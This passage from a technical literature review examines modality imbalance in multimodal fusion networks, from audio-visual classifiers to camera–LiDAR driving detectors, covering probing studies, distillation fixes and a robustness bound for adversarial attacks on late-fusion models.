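Wu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to differences in learning speed, which they measure by the size of the updates to each group of weights relative to the weights themselves. Across their runs, the gap in speed followed much the same distribution as the gap in utilization. Causation could run either way, since a branch that receives little error will also learn slowly. Their intervention provides better evidence. When they gave the slower input extra training steps, the average utilization gap fell from about 0.1 to zero on ModelNet40, though only from 0.4 to 0.3 on gestures.

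### What the encoders had learned

Du and colleagues tested branch quality directly. They put linear probes on the encoders (the parts of the branches that extract features) of late-fusion video classifiers, and on the same encoders trained alone. VGG-Sound is a set of videos labelled by what can be heard in them, and UCF101 a set of human actions. With the simplest fusion, a single linear layer, the results were:

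| Encoder | After joint training (%) | Trained alone (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound, RGB | 15.56 | 23.17 | −7.61 |
| VGG-Sound, audio | 43.44 | 45.15 | −1.71 |
| UCF101, RGB | 75.66 | 77.08 | −1.42 |
| UCF101, optical flow | 48.08 | 74.99 | −26.91 |

All four encoders were worse after joint training, which agrees with the laziness theory. But in each pair, one encoder lost far more accuracy than the other, which is modality imbalance in the strict sense. On VGG-Sound, the RGB encoder lost a third of its accuracy and the audio encoder lost about 4%.

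By itself, optical flow was within about two points of RGB on UCF101, so a shortage of information can't explain why its encoder lost 27 points. The fusion method made a large difference. With an attention-based fusion layer, the flow encoder fell to 7.72%, while the RGB encoder still scored 74.84%. The two neglected encoders were also far behind their separately trained counterparts throughout training, which shows that they never learned the missing features, rather than learning them early and losing them later.

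Training the encoders separately also has a drawback. In some VGG-Sound classes, the joint network's accuracy exceeded the sum of the RGB and audio networks' accuracies. Du and colleagues attribute this to paired features, which no single-input network can learn.

### Equal inputs with an unequal start

In most of these experiments, the inputs differ in both information and learning speed. Kleinman and colleagues removed both differences in their blurring experiment by giving the two pathways the left and right halves of the same photographs, as a simple model of two eyes. Without the blur, the units in the last layer responded about equally to both halves, so the temporary blurring caused the lasting bias.

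They measured it unit by unit. They hold the right half fixed, vary the left half across many pictures and record the variance of the unit's output, V_left. Doing the reverse gives V_right. The unit's score is

(V_left − V_right) / (V_left + V_right)

A score of 1 means the unit responds only to the left half, −1 only to the right, and 0 equally to both. A unit with variances of 9 and 1 would score 0.8.

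Mismatching the two halves also works as a handicap. In another experiment, both halves stayed sharp but for a while came from different pictures, and the network had to name the class of one or the other at random. When this went on long enough, each unit responded to only one half, even after normal training. The final accuracy fell less than these scores would suggest, because the network could still use each half separately. After the blurring, the network also reached good accuracy from the sharp half alone, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little sign that it now relied almost entirely on one input.

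Accuracy fell further when the task needed both inputs. A network given two frames from a Kinetics video can use the motion between them, which neither frame contains. Mismatching the frames for a limited period early in training cut final accuracy by up to 20%. The same disturbance had much less effect on a network that learned to reconstruct hidden patches of the frames before it learned to classify.

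These results show that a head start is enough to create a bias, but not that equal inputs usually become imbalanced on their own. When Wu and colleagues trained networks on duplicated inputs, individual networks did favor one input without any imposed handicap. The difference may be due to network design. Kleinman and colleagues sum the two pathways partway through the network and process the result in shared layers, and Zhang and colleagues' analysis of linear networks predicts less bias when more layers are shared.

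### An input that is quick to memorise

The most extreme failure comes from Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*. They turned ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, into an artificial task with three inputs. Each input has its own pool of photographs, and each example combines three different pictures of the same class, one from each pool. Changing the pool sizes let them make one input much richer than the others without changing the kind of data or the type of network.

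| Share of the photographs in each pool | Encoder accuracy after joint training (%) | Encoder accuracy when trained alone (%) | Joint network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1%, 1%, 99% | 6.7, 6.4, 2.6 | 6.5, 6.1, 74.4 | 14.3 |
| 1%, 30%, 69% | 6.7, 6.0, 6.1 | 6.5, 63.8, 71.9 | 10.7 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 41.9, 42.3, 42.4 | 46.8, 47.1, 73.0 | 72.3 |
| 33%, 33%, 34% | 52.9, 52.9, 52.5 | 64.9, 65.4, 65.1 | 87.1 |

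In the first row, the encoder with nearly all the photographs scores 2.6% after joint training, against 74.4% when trained alone. Each small pool holds one percent of ImageNet, about 13 pictures per class, and the procedure reuses them until every picture in the large pool has partners. In each pass through the data, the network therefore sees each small-pool picture about 99 times and each large-pool picture once. It probably memorises the small pools, which is enough to get every training label right and leaves almost no error to train the encoder with the large pool. Burenko and Vetrov conclude that the training loss reached zero before any encoder had learned useful features, though they infer this from the encoders' scores.

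The 2.6% may understate what the third encoder had learned. The two-input experiments scored an encoder by multiplying its features by its own share of the fusion layer's weights, and the three-input scores seem to come from the same procedure. A new probe trained on the encoder's features could have scored higher. But the full joint network reached only 14.3%, so whatever the third encoder had learned did little for the network's accuracy.

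More surprisingly, the second row shows that the network does slightly worse when 30% of the photographs are moved to the second input, even though it then has two rich inputs. As long as one input is small enough to memorise, the quality of the others hardly matters. With equal pools, each encoder still loses 12 or 13 points, but the joint network easily beats any of them. This is close to laziness as Du and colleagues describe it.

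Another of their experiments separates the effect of a weak input from that of a quickly learned one. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they gave two inputs equal pools of photographs and then added heavy noise to one input, which made it both uninformative and slow to learn. A network trained on the noisy input alone scored 7.0%, but the joint network reached 70.2%, slightly above the roughly 68% of a network trained on the clean input alone. They also tried an input with only 5% of the photographs, which was quick to learn and scored 22.9% alone. Its partner scored 76.3% alone, but the joint network scored only 34.0%, so this input did far more harm than the noisy one despite being more informative.

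Joint training can also improve a branch. Burenko and Vetrov trained a network on Hateful Memes, a task where the picture and its caption often have to be read together. The network's image encoder scored 53.8% and its text encoder 72.2%, against 51.4% and 71.3% for the same encoders trained alone. The gains are small, and Burenko and Vetrov aren't sure the network learned from both inputs.

### Training the branches before fusion

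If the branch that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, training the slower branch first should help. In *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors speaking lines with different emotions. They trained the audio branch alone for 5 epochs and the visual branch alone for either 1 or 100, then trained both together. The longer visual training raised the final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%.

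They explain the gain by extending the competition theorem from randomly initialized networks to pretrained ones. In their analysis, pretraining can strengthen the competition, leave it unchanged or reverse it so that the other modality wins. If the two modalities are about evenly matched when joint training starts, neither crowds out the other, and the bound on the test error shrinks from the order of 1/K to 1/K² for K classes.

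At least two other factors could explain some of the large 21-point gain. The visual branch trained for 99 more epochs, which would improve it even if there were no competition. The data split may also matter. Burenko and Vetrov found that earlier work on CREMA-D often put clips of the same actors in both the training and test sets, so networks could score higher by recognising faces and voices. When they separated the actors, the accuracy of six published methods fell by 7 to 17 points, and the best dropped from 80.9% to 65.0%. Tang and colleagues' 81.3% is closer to the scores with shared actors. If their split had the same flaw, the longer visual training could have raised accuracy by helping the network recognise the actors' faces.

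Pretraining also failed when Wang and colleagues pretrained the sound and RGB branches on Kinetics and then trained them together. The network reached 71.7%, still below RGB alone. Tang and colleagues would reply that pretraining has to leave the branches evenly matched, which training each one as far as possible doesn't ensure. That is plausible, but it needs testing on more datasets, with the total amount of training held equal.

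### Which explanation fits best

Unequal information is the weakest explanation for modality imbalance. Imbalance appeared between two almost equally useful views of an object, and the optical-flow encoder lost more than a third of its accuracy on UCF101 although flow is nearly as informative as RGB. Conversely, the noisy photographs did little harm although they were an almost worthless input.

Learning speed fits more of the results. Colour is easier to learn than the shape of a digit, and about 13,000 repeated pictures are easier to fit than a million different ones. But "speed" is partly a label for whatever the network learns first, so it can explain the results only if it is measured independently. A first step would be to time how long a network takes to learn from each input alone.

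Memorisation explains why a fusion network is sometimes less accurate than one trained on the best single input. Relying on the input it learns fastest does little harm if that input generalises well, but if the network can only memorise it, the training error vanishes and the result is useless on new data. Memorisation can't fully explain the imbalance, however. When Wu and colleagues trained on ModelNet40 with a penalty on large weights, a standard way to limit overfitting, the imbalance between the two views grew with the strength of the penalty.

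The network's initial state also matters, though the best evidence for this comes from handicaps that experimenters imposed deliberately. This is compatible with the explanation based on learning speed, because a branch can get ahead in training if its input is easier to learn from, if it has a head start or, when the inputs are similar, by chance.

### From short clips to 3D detection

The general mechanism should carry over to a camera–LiDAR detector, which also trains its branches on one loss, but the sizes of the effects probably won't. A video clip has one label, which can often be guessed from either input alone. A detector has to find many objects in every frame and place each within a few metres at most, which is hard to do from images alone. Heavy reliance on LiDAR may therefore be the right solution for a detector, whereas a video classifier that doesn't use the images is usually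 missing useful information.

The extreme ImageNet result depends on one input having a hundredth as much data as another. In a driving dataset, the camera and LiDAR record the same scenes, so neither has more examples. A detector could still memorise its training data, because *nuScenes* has only 1,000 scenes and the frames within a scene look similar. But it must fit the position, size and heading of every object as well as its class, so its training error is less likely to reach zero.

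It is also unclear from the clips which sensor a detector would learn first. LiDAR seems more likely, because it measures position directly. Pretraining or the design of the fusion layers could change that order. On UCF101, the fusion layer design changed the optical-flow encoder's score by 40 points.

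## Measurements of camera and LiDAR use in driving networks

Measurements on driving networks show fairly clearly that 3D detectors usually favour LiDAR, a question that experiments on short clips leave open. The measurements also show that joint training can leave the camera branch much worse than it could be. It is less clear whether this imbalance matters, and how much of it comes from joint training rather than from how engineers build and pretrain these networks.

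### How much each sensor can do alone

Cheng and colleagues collected the published scores of five fusion detectors, along with the scores of versions that use only one sensor. In mAP points, these were:

| Detector | Camera alone | LiDAR alone | Both | Gain from adding the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 33.3 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 8.8 |
| UVTR | 36.2 | 60.9 | 65.4 | 4.5 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 22.7 | 64.9 | 67.9 | 3.0 |
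| TransFusion | – | 65.5 | 68.9 | 3.4 |
| DeepInteraction | – | 69.2 | 69.9 | 0.7 |

BEVFusion-MIT is the BEVFusion described earlier. A group at Peking University gave the same name to its own, similar detector.

For detection, LiDAR is the more informative sensor. The LiDAR-only versions all come within nine points of the full detector, while the camera-only versions trail it by at least 29. Adding the camera also tends to help less when the LiDAR-only version is better. *Fusion4CA* (2026) attributes such small gains to excessive reliance on LiDAR, and *LiteFusion* (2025) lists the same fault in existing detectors. But as with the invented detector, a small gain could also mean that the images mostly contain information LiDAR already supplies.

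The rows aren't strictly comparable either, because they come from different papers and settings. For example, Liu and colleagues report 68.5 for the full version of BEVFusion-MIT, so the 66.4 in the table probably comes from a smaller configuration.

The ranking of the sensors reverses, with cameras ahead of LiDAR, when the task is to map the ground. In BEV map segmentation, a network marks which parts of the ground are road, pedestrian crossing, walkway, stop line, car park or lane divider. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the categories. In Liu and colleagues' tests, BEVFusion reached 56.6 with cameras alone and 62.7 with both sensors, while the best LiDAR-only network reached 48.6. The camera's lead was largest for car parks (50.7 against 31.7) and almost disappeared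 for walkways (58.4 against 57.5). LiDAR therefore isn't the better sensor for driving in general, and a lack of useful information from the camera can't explain why a network neglects it on this task.

### Objects that only one sensor finds

Averages don't show which objects each sensor is good at finding. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a LiDAR-only detector, TransFusion-L, on the same *nuScenes* scenes and recorded whether each detector found each of 187,544 labelled objects. A detection counted if its box overlapped the true box, seen from above, with an intersection over union greater than 0.3.

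StreamPETR, which uses only cameras, scores 55.0 mAP, far above the camera-only versions that Cheng and colleagues listed. The low scores of those versions are therefore partly due to the networks themselves rather than to the limits of camera images.

| Objects | Found by camera only (%) | LiDAR only (%) | Both (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.6 | 22.4 | 37.8 | 31.2 |
| Traffic cones | 16.8 | 14.3 | 30.2 | 38.7 |
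| Bicycles | 14.2 | 18.5 | 21.3 | 46.0 |
| Pedestrians | 13.7 | 20.8 | 28.4 | 37.1 |
| Cars | 5.3 | 19.6 | 52.1 | 23.0 |
| Trucks | 2.9 | 24.2 | 46.5 | 26.4 |
| Within 10 m | 10.4 | 13.5 | 70.9 | 5.2 |
| 10–30 m | 11.3 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 19.7 |
| 30–50 m | 7.7 | 26.9 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| Beyond 50 m | 3.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 58.3 |

Traffic cones are the only type in the table that the camera finds more often than LiDAR does. But more than a fifth of the pedestrians that at least one detector found were found only by the camera. A network that made poor use of its images could miss many of these pedestrians while its mAP, an average over ten classes, fell by only a few points.

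LiDAR's lead over the camera grows from about 3 points within 10 metres to 19 points between 30 and 50 metres, so distance clearly affects which sensor detects an object. Cao and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they conclude that an object's size, rather than its distance, determines this. They also stress, correctly, that camera-only detections peak between 10 and 30 metres, a range where engineers usually expect LiDAR to do better. But the peak is less than one point above the nearest band, and LiDAR-only detections are twice as common in that range.

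Combinations of properties are more informative. The camera alone found 54% to 67% of cones and pedestrians hit by fewer than five laser points, depending on the rule. Large objects such as trucks often still return 5 to 20 points from more than 50 metres away, and LiDAR alone found 58% of those that did.

LiDAR's advantage over the camera also varied with direction. It found 7 percentage points more of the objects in front of the car and 20 points more of those behind it. Cao and colleagues suspect the cause is the rear camera, whose wider lens gives each object fewer pixels.

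These percentages depend on the choice of detectors. With an older camera detector, FCOS3D, the share of pedestrians that only the camera found drops from 13.7% to 6.4%. However, the share found only by the camera was higher for pedestrians than for cars with every camera detector tested, and also on two other driving datasets, KITTI and Waymo. The study doesn't count false detections or break the results down by weather or lighting.

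Cao and colleagues call LiDAR's lead "modality dominance", but they measured it on detectors that shared no features, so in the terms used here it is a difference in informativeness. A fusion network could still ignore the camera when detecting cones, or rely on it too heavily when detecting trucks.

### How much fusion detectors rely on each sensor

Cheng and colleagues measured how much trained fusion detectors rely on each sensor by disturbing one sensor at a time. They either gave randomly chosen camera pixels random values or moved randomly chosen LiDAR points to random positions. On the small "mini" version of *nuScenes*, accuracy fell considerably more when they disturbed the LiDAR. LiDAR is therefore the dominant modality in these detectors, at least under random noise.

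The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because randomising the same share of pixels and points is probably a harsher test of LiDAR. Neighbouring pixels usually look alike, so a network can often recover a scene from an image in which many pixels are wrong. But a distant pedestrian may have only a few laser points, and moving one of them both removes evidence of the pedestrian and puts a false point elsewhere.

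Tests with random noise also give little information about how a network responds to deliberate attacks. Random noise pushes the features in arbitrary directions, many of which hardly affect the output, whereas an attacker looks for the direction that does the most damage. Cheng and colleagues' own patch attacks alter the camera input, although random noise does less harm in the camera than in the LiDAR. Most natural faults don't resemble random noise either. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tests such faults with 16 combinations of camera and LiDAR corruptions, and reports substantial drops in performance in six detectors and four map-building networks during bad weather and sensor failures.

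Heavy reliance on LiDAR could still be the right choice if the network turned to the camera where the camera was better. Cao and colleagues tested this indirectly by telling four finished detectors how reliable each sensor was likely to be at each place. Their reliability map gives every cell of the BEV map two scores, S_C for the camera and S_L for LiDAR. These estimate the share of objects each sensor would find there, from the distance, the direction and the local density of laser points. A small added layer then computes

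s_C = w_C · F_C + λ log S_C

and the same for LiDAR, where F_C stands for the camera features in the cell and w_C and λ are learned. A softmax turns s_C and s_L into two weights that sum to 1, and the layer multiplies each sensor's features by its weight. Suppose the features alone would give the sensors equal weight, λ is 1 and the map predicts that the camera finds 40% of objects and LiDAR 80%. The camera then gets a weight of one third and LiDAR two thirds.

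Cao and colleagues froze the backbones, the large networks that extract features from each sensor, and trained only the fusion stage. On average over five runs, the map raised the scores as follows:

| Detector | Original mAP | With the reliability map | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.5 | 68.8 | 1.3 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 68.5 | 69.6 | 1.1 |
| FUTR3D | 67.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 |
| GAFusion | 72.1 | 72.2 | 0.1 |

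The gain for GAFusion was not statistically significant. For BEVFusion, the same extra training without the map raised the score by 0.3 points, so the map accounts for about 0.8 points of the gain. A random map lowered the score by 0.2 points, so it is unlikely that just any extra signal would have helped. Cao and colleagues think FUTR3D and GAFusion gained less because they already adapt their weighting to the scene. The comparison between FUTR3D and TransFusion supports this explanation, since the two started with almost the same score.

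These gains suggest that some detectors weight their sensors imperfectly, though not very badly on clean data. The map still favours LiDAR on average, because LiDAR finds more objects in every distance band, and the gains probably come from shifting weight to the camera in particular places. Because the backbones were frozen, the experiment couldn't test how much a detector would gain from better camera features.

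### What joint training does to each branch

*UBD-Bench* (Ang Liu et al.) measures those features by comparing each branch of a fusion network with the same branch trained on its own sensor alone.

Liu and colleagues probe a camera branch by cutting the camera-only network and the fusion network just after the camera features reach the BEV map and before any LiDAR features join them. They freeze everything up to the cut and train matching new heads on the two sets of features. They do the same for the LiDAR branches.

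They did this for ten networks, counting the detection and segmentation versions of BEVFusion separately, across four tasks. The tasks are detection, BEV map segmentation, map construction (drawing road markings and boundaries as lines), and occupancy prediction (estimating which parts of the 3D space around the car contain something).

All ten camera branches were worse after joint training. The losses were largest in detection. BEVFusion's camera features fell from 33.47 to 11.58 mAP, and those of CMT, a detector that combines the sensors through attention, fell from 36.43 to 10.50. The LiDAR branches changed much less and not always for the worse, as four of the networks show:

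| Task and network | Camera branch, trained alone → jointly | LiDAR branch, trained alone → jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, CMT (mAP) | 36.43 → 10.50 | 61.64 → 61.88 |
| Map construction, HIMap (mAP) | 64.41 → 57.17 | 65.08 → 64.37 |
| Map construction, MapTRv2 (mAP) | 60.93 → 53.65 | 58.53 → 61.86 |
| Map segmentation, MapPrior (mIoU) | 56.56 → 51.34 | 47.69 → 45.67 |

CMT and MapTRv2 therefore have modality imbalance in the strict sense. In MapTRv2, the camera branch did better than the LiDAR branch when each was trained alone, but joint training reversed the order. A difference in how informative the two sensors are can't explain that reversal.

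MapPrior's results look more like laziness in Du and colleagues' sense, since both branches lost quality. The camera branch lost about 9% of its score and the LiDAR branch 4%, but the camera branch remained the better one. Map segmentation is the clearest case here of a task in which the camera outperforms LiDAR both before and after joint training. The camera loss was smallest in occupancy prediction, where the camera branch of CONet, the only network tested, fell from 20.80 to 20.10.

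The detection results indicate that BEVFusion's camera branch would be a poor backup if an attacker corrupted the LiDAR. Even a new head trained for the camera features would score only about 12 mAP, and the existing head never learned to work from those features alone. The probe is much less informative about an attack on the camera, because it measures how much useful information the features contain when the images are clean. An attacker only needs the later layers to react to changes in those features, so an attack through the camera could still succeed even if the camera branch is poor.

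### Where the camera features lose their quality

Camera data passes through three parts of BEVFusion before fusion: the image backbone, the neck, which combines features of different resolutions, and the BEV encoder, which estimates depth and places the features on the map. To find out which part was responsible for the loss, Liu and colleagues moved the cut further and further back towards the camera and trained everything after it from scratch. For BEVFusion's detector, this gave:

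| Parts trained from scratch | Features from the camera-only network | Features from the fusion network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 33.47 | 11.58 | −21.89 |
| Head and BEV encoder | 34.43 | 15.11 | −19.32 |
| Head, BEV encoder and neck | 33.39 | 23.84 | −9.55 |
| The same and the last stage of the backbone | 33.12 | 26.67 | −6.45 |

A further cut, before the last two stages of the backbone, also harmed the camera-only network, so Liu and colleagues exclude it as unreliable.

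They conclude that all three parts lose quality and that the loss is most severe at the finished BEV map. But the gap should usually be largest at that map wherever the damage occurred, because features at the end of the pathway contain the damage from every earlier part and the probe there retrains only the head.

Retraining the BEV encoder alone recovers only about 2.6 points of the 21.9-point gap. Retraining the neck as well recovers another 9.8, and adding the last stage of the backbone recovers 3.1 more. This counts against the prediction that joint training would mainly fail to teach the camera branch to estimate depth. If the BEV encoder had just not learned to do this, training a new one should have closed most of the gap. A weaker form of the prediction could still be true, because a new BEV encoder can only estimate depth from cues that the backbone and neck have preserved.

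The results for the other tasks match only in part. In MapTR, a network for map construction, the loss shrinks steadily from 10.67 to 2.58 points as the cut moves back. In occupancy prediction, the loss is smaller after retraining the BEV encoder (0.20) than after retraining the neck as well (1.20), though differences this small may not mean much.

### Whether a poor camera branch is a fault

The camera branch may instead score badly because it has specialised. In a fusion network, LiDAR already supplies the positions of objects, so the camera branch only has to encode what LiDAR lacks, such as colour or the difference between a pedestrian and a post. The probe tests the branch alone on the whole task, so a well-specialised branch would score badly even if the fusion network used it well.

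This explanation fits the large drop in detection, which relies heavily on LiDAR. It fits the map tasks less well, because the camera alone does about as well as LiDAR or better on them, but specialisation could still explain part of the loss.

Liu and colleagues carried out an experiment that bears on this. They used distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The camera-only network served as the teacher, and during joint training they penalised the fusion network when its camera features differed from the teacher's:

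loss = task loss + λ × mean squared difference between the two camera BEV maps

They discarded the teacher after training, so the finished network had the same design as before. If the charitable explanation were complete, this penalty should have been useless or harmful, because it would have made the camera branch duplicate what LiDAR already provided.

Instead, the full network improved on all four tasks. In detection, the camera branch reached 32.48 mAP, a gain of 20.42, which brought it close to the 33.47 of the camera-only branch. The other three tasks allow a comparison of the two gains:

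| Task and network | Gain in the camera branch | Full network before → after | Gain in the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map construction, MapTR (mAP) | 3.12 | 61.97 → 64.49 | 2.52 |
| Map segmentation, BEVFusion (mIoU) | 6.16 | 59.83 → 60.45 | 0.62 |
| Occupancy, CONet (IoU) | 1.40 | 25.30 → 29.30 | 4.00 |

The camera branches had therefore been missing useful information, so the strong form of the charitable explanation is probably wrong. The gains still give a weaker form some support. In map segmentation, the camera branch recovered 6 points but the full network gained only a tenth of that, as one would expect if most of the recovered information was already available from LiDAR.

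The occupancy result is odd in the other direction, since the full network gained nearly three times as much as its camera branch. Some of that gain may come from the extra training signal in general rather than from repairing the camera features. A control with a different teacher would help, such as an earlier jointly trained camera branch with the same weaknesses.

The branch's starting scores also differ between the distillation results and the main results. For detection, the reported gain implies a starting score of 12.06 mAP, while the main results give 11.58. For segmentation, the distillation table gives 49.30, while the main results give 51.20. The detection difference is trivial next to a gain of 20 points, but the segmentation difference is three times as large as the full network's gain of 0.62, although it concerns only the branch. The distilled segmentation network also scored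 60.45, below the 62.7 that the original BEVFusion paper reports without distillation, so its improvement may come from making up for a weak baseline.

A more direct test would pair each camera branch with the same frozen LiDAR branch and train a new fusion head on each pair. If joint training had specialised the camera branch to complement LiDAR, the pair with that branch should score higher, even though the branch scores worse alone. If the pair with the camera-only branch scored higher, specialisation would be a poor explanation for the jointly trained branch's lower score alone.

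### Dominance by design

Part of LiDAR's dominance comes from decisions that engineers make before joint training starts, rather than from what the network learns.

BEVFusion-MIT is trained "end to end" in the sense that every part can change during joint training, but not every part starts from scratch. The standard recipe for its detector starts from a fully trained LiDAR-only detector. The image backbone starts from weights learned on nuImages, a collection of labelled street photographs, while the neck and the BEV encoder start untrained. With this unequal start, the shared error can leave the camera branch with little to learn from.

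If the networks in *UBD-Bench* followed this recipe, it would explain why more than half of the detection loss disappears when the neck and the BEV encoder are retrained from scratch. It would explain less of the remaining loss in the backbone, which had already been trained to recognise objects in photographs, though that isn't the same as learning features for 3D detection.

BEVFusion's training for map segmentation doesn't start from an already trained LiDAR network, and the camera branch lost only 9% of its score there, compared with 65% in detection. The starting weights may contribute to this gap, but the two tasks also differ in how useful the camera is. Isolating the effect of the starting weights would require training the same detector several times with different ones and probing each version.

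Other engineers have chosen different training orders. The Peking University BEVFusion trains a camera network and a LiDAR network first and then combines them. *Lidar Fusion MultiTask Model Training*, which documents a reference pipeline from the driving-chip maker Horizon Robotics, trains the camera network before the fusion network. Liu and colleagues note in their BEVFusion paper that TransFusion freezes its camera encoder. This prevents joint training from damaging the encoder, but also from adapting it to work with LiDAR.

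The way a detector proposes objects can also favour LiDAR. Many recent detectors end in a transformer that takes a set of queries, each a list of numbers that becomes one candidate object. According to Cheng and colleagues, TransFusion and DeepInteraction build their queries from LiDAR features and use the fused features to choose among them. *SARFusion* (2026) describes TransFusion as refining LiDAR proposals with image features. The camera can influence where such a detector looks and how it classifies what it finds there, but an object that barely shows up in the LiDAR data starts at a disadvantage.

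Imbalance also occurs without LiDAR-based queries. BEVFusion-MIT takes its queries from the fused map, and its camera branch still lost almost two thirds of its detection score. UVTR's queries are learned parameters that aren't derived from either sensor, yet adding the camera to its LiDAR version raises the score by only 4.5 points.

According to *Geometry-Aware Fisheye-LiDAR Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection in Low-Overlap Setups* (2026), the detector DAL uses camera features only to classify objects and estimate its confidence, and relies on LiDAR for the position and shape of each box. A test that measured only how accurately DAL placed boxes would find that the camera hardly mattered, as DAL's designers intended. An attack on the images could still make DAL misclassify an object or discard the detection because of low confidence.

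A detector's design can also make it depend on the camera. In F-PointNet, an older detector, an image network first draws boxes around objects in the picture. The detector then searches for each object among the laser points in the wedge of space behind its box. It therefore misses any object that the image network misses, even if LiDAR recorded the object clearly. The detector depends on the camera to find objects even though LiDAR measures their positions better.

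In *MV2DFusion*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier designs for favouring one sensor. Their detector takes queries from both an image detector and a LiDAR detector, so an object can reach the fusion stage if either detector finds it. This should make it harder to hide an object by attacking one sensor, but it may also give an attacker two ways to insert an object that isn't there.

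## A robustness bound and its test on audio-visual networks

Most camera–LiDAR detectors rely mainly on LiDAR, but LiDAR isn't necessarily the best sensor to attack. Yang and colleagues derived a lower bound on how far an attacker must change one input of a late-fusion classifier to alter its decision. The bound depends on how heavily the network weights that modality and how strongly the modality's features react to small input changes, so the best target could be either the dominant modality or another one. They then attacked networks that recognise human actions from sound and pictures.

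### Margins, factors and constants

The analysis uses the plain late-fusion classifier, which adds up a contribution from each modality. Let D be the correct class's score minus the score of some wrong class. The network ranks the correct class above that wrong class as long as D is positive.

A modality's contribution to the lead depends on its features and on two lists of weights, one for each class. Its integration factor, c, is the length of the difference between the two lists. Its margin, m, is found by multiplying the features by that difference, adding up the products and dividing by c. The margin measures how far the features lie from the nearest point where the modality favours neither class, and is negative if the modality favours the wrong one. Suppose the weights are (3, 1) for the correct class and (0, −3) for the wrong one, and the features are (2, 1). The difference is (3,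 4), so c is 5. The products add up to 10, so m is 2, and the modality contributes c × m = 10 to the lead.

With two modalities, the lead is

D = c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + β

where β is a constant for the two classes that no change to the inputs affects.

The Lipschitz constant, t, is the largest change in the margin per unit of change in the input, measured in the L2 norm. A fragile modality has a large t. If t is 4, shifting the input by 0.1 changes the margin by at most 0.4.

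### How the bound follows

Suppose an attacker changes only modality 1, by an amount r. The decision flips when D reaches zero. Since m₂ and β stay the same, the attack has to lower m₁ by D/c₁. But a change of size r can lower m₁ by at most t₁r, so the attack can't succeed unless t₁r is at least D/c₁. The robustness radius for modality 1 therefore satisfies

r₁ ≥ (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + β) / (c₁t₁)

For an attack on modality 2, the denominator is c₂t₂ and the numerator stays the same. Yang and colleagues call the product c × t the vulnerability indicator of a modality. The bound is the smallest result across all wrong classes, because an attack succeeds if the network predicts any of them.

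An attacker who changes both inputs faces a slightly lower bound:

r ≥ (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + β) / √((c₁t₁)² + (c₂t₂)²)

If one indicator is much larger than the other, the square root is close to the larger one, and changing the second input as well gains the attacker almost nothing.

This example has two modalities, A and B, and β is zero. The table compares a network that favours A with one that treats both equally, first when A and B are equally stable and then when B is fragile.

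| Network | Factors c (A, B) | Margins m (A, B) | Constants t (A, B) | Bound for attack on A | Bound for attack on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 2, 0.5 | 1, 0.4 | 1, 1 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Balanced | 1.25, 1.25 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Favours A, B fragile | 2, 0.5 | 1, 0.4 | 1, 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Balanced, B fragile | 1.25, 1.25 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the lead is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.2, and dividing it by 2 and by 0.5 gives the two bounds. Balancing the network raises its weakest bound from 1.1 to 2.0 when both modalities are stable, but lowers it from 1.1 to 0.5 when B is fragile. With these numbers, balancing helps only if B's constant is below about 1.8.

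Rebalancing in this example improves B's margin and gives B more weight, and only the added weight does harm. If training improved B's margin to 1 but left the factors at 2 and 0.5, the lead would be 2.5. The bounds with a fragile B would then be 1.25 for both modalities, better than before. A better branch protects the network against attacks on either input, while extra weight on a fragile branch makes the network easier to attack through that branch's input. An engineer who wants robustness should therefore train the neglected branch well, but be careful about how much the final decision depends on it.

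### Reliance and leverage

A network's preferred modality need not have the larger factor c, although Yang and colleagues assume it does. Halving a branch's final weights and doubling its features halves c and doubles m and t, but leaves every prediction unchanged, so c alone can't measure a preference. Only the products c × m and c × t are meaningful. The first is the modality's contribution to the lead, roughly what the lead loses if the modality's features are set to zero, so it is close to a measure of reliance. The second is the attacker's leverage.

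The two can differ greatly. In the third row of the table, A contributes 2.0 to the lead and B only 0.2, yet both have a leverage of 2. An engineer who blanked each input in turn would conclude that B hardly mattered, although the bound gives B no more protection than A. So the formula makes the dominant modality the best target only when that modality is at least as fragile as the other, relative to its margin.

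Even then, the bound can't prove which target is best, because it is only a lower limit. Bounds of 1.1 and 4.4 are compatible with true radii of 6 and 5, which would make the second modality easier to attack. Successful attacks provide an upper limit, since if an attack works with a change of 1.0, the radius is at most 1.0.

### Attacks on sound and pictures

Kinetics-Sounds contains ten-second clips of 31 actions that people can usually both see and hear, such as playing an instrument. Yang and colleagues used a late-fusion network with an 18-layer branch for each modality, and gave it the soundtrack and three frames of each clip. They attacked one modality at a time, using PGD with an L2 budget of 1.0, and also tested the network with each modality removed in turn. They compared plain joint training with three rebalancing methods. OGM slows the branch that is ahead, PMR helps the slower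 branch by using a typical feature vector for each class, and Gradient Blending reweights the losses.

| Training | Clean | Vision attacked | Audio attacked | Vision missing | Audio missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.643 | 0.616 | 0.110 | 0.480 | 0.230 |
| OGM | 0.651 | 0.624 | 0.116 | 0.463 | 0.207 |
| PMR | 0.689 | 0.649 | 0.152 | 0.484 | 0.315 |
| Gradient Blending | 0.704 | 0.656 | 0.157 | 0.483 | 0.430 |

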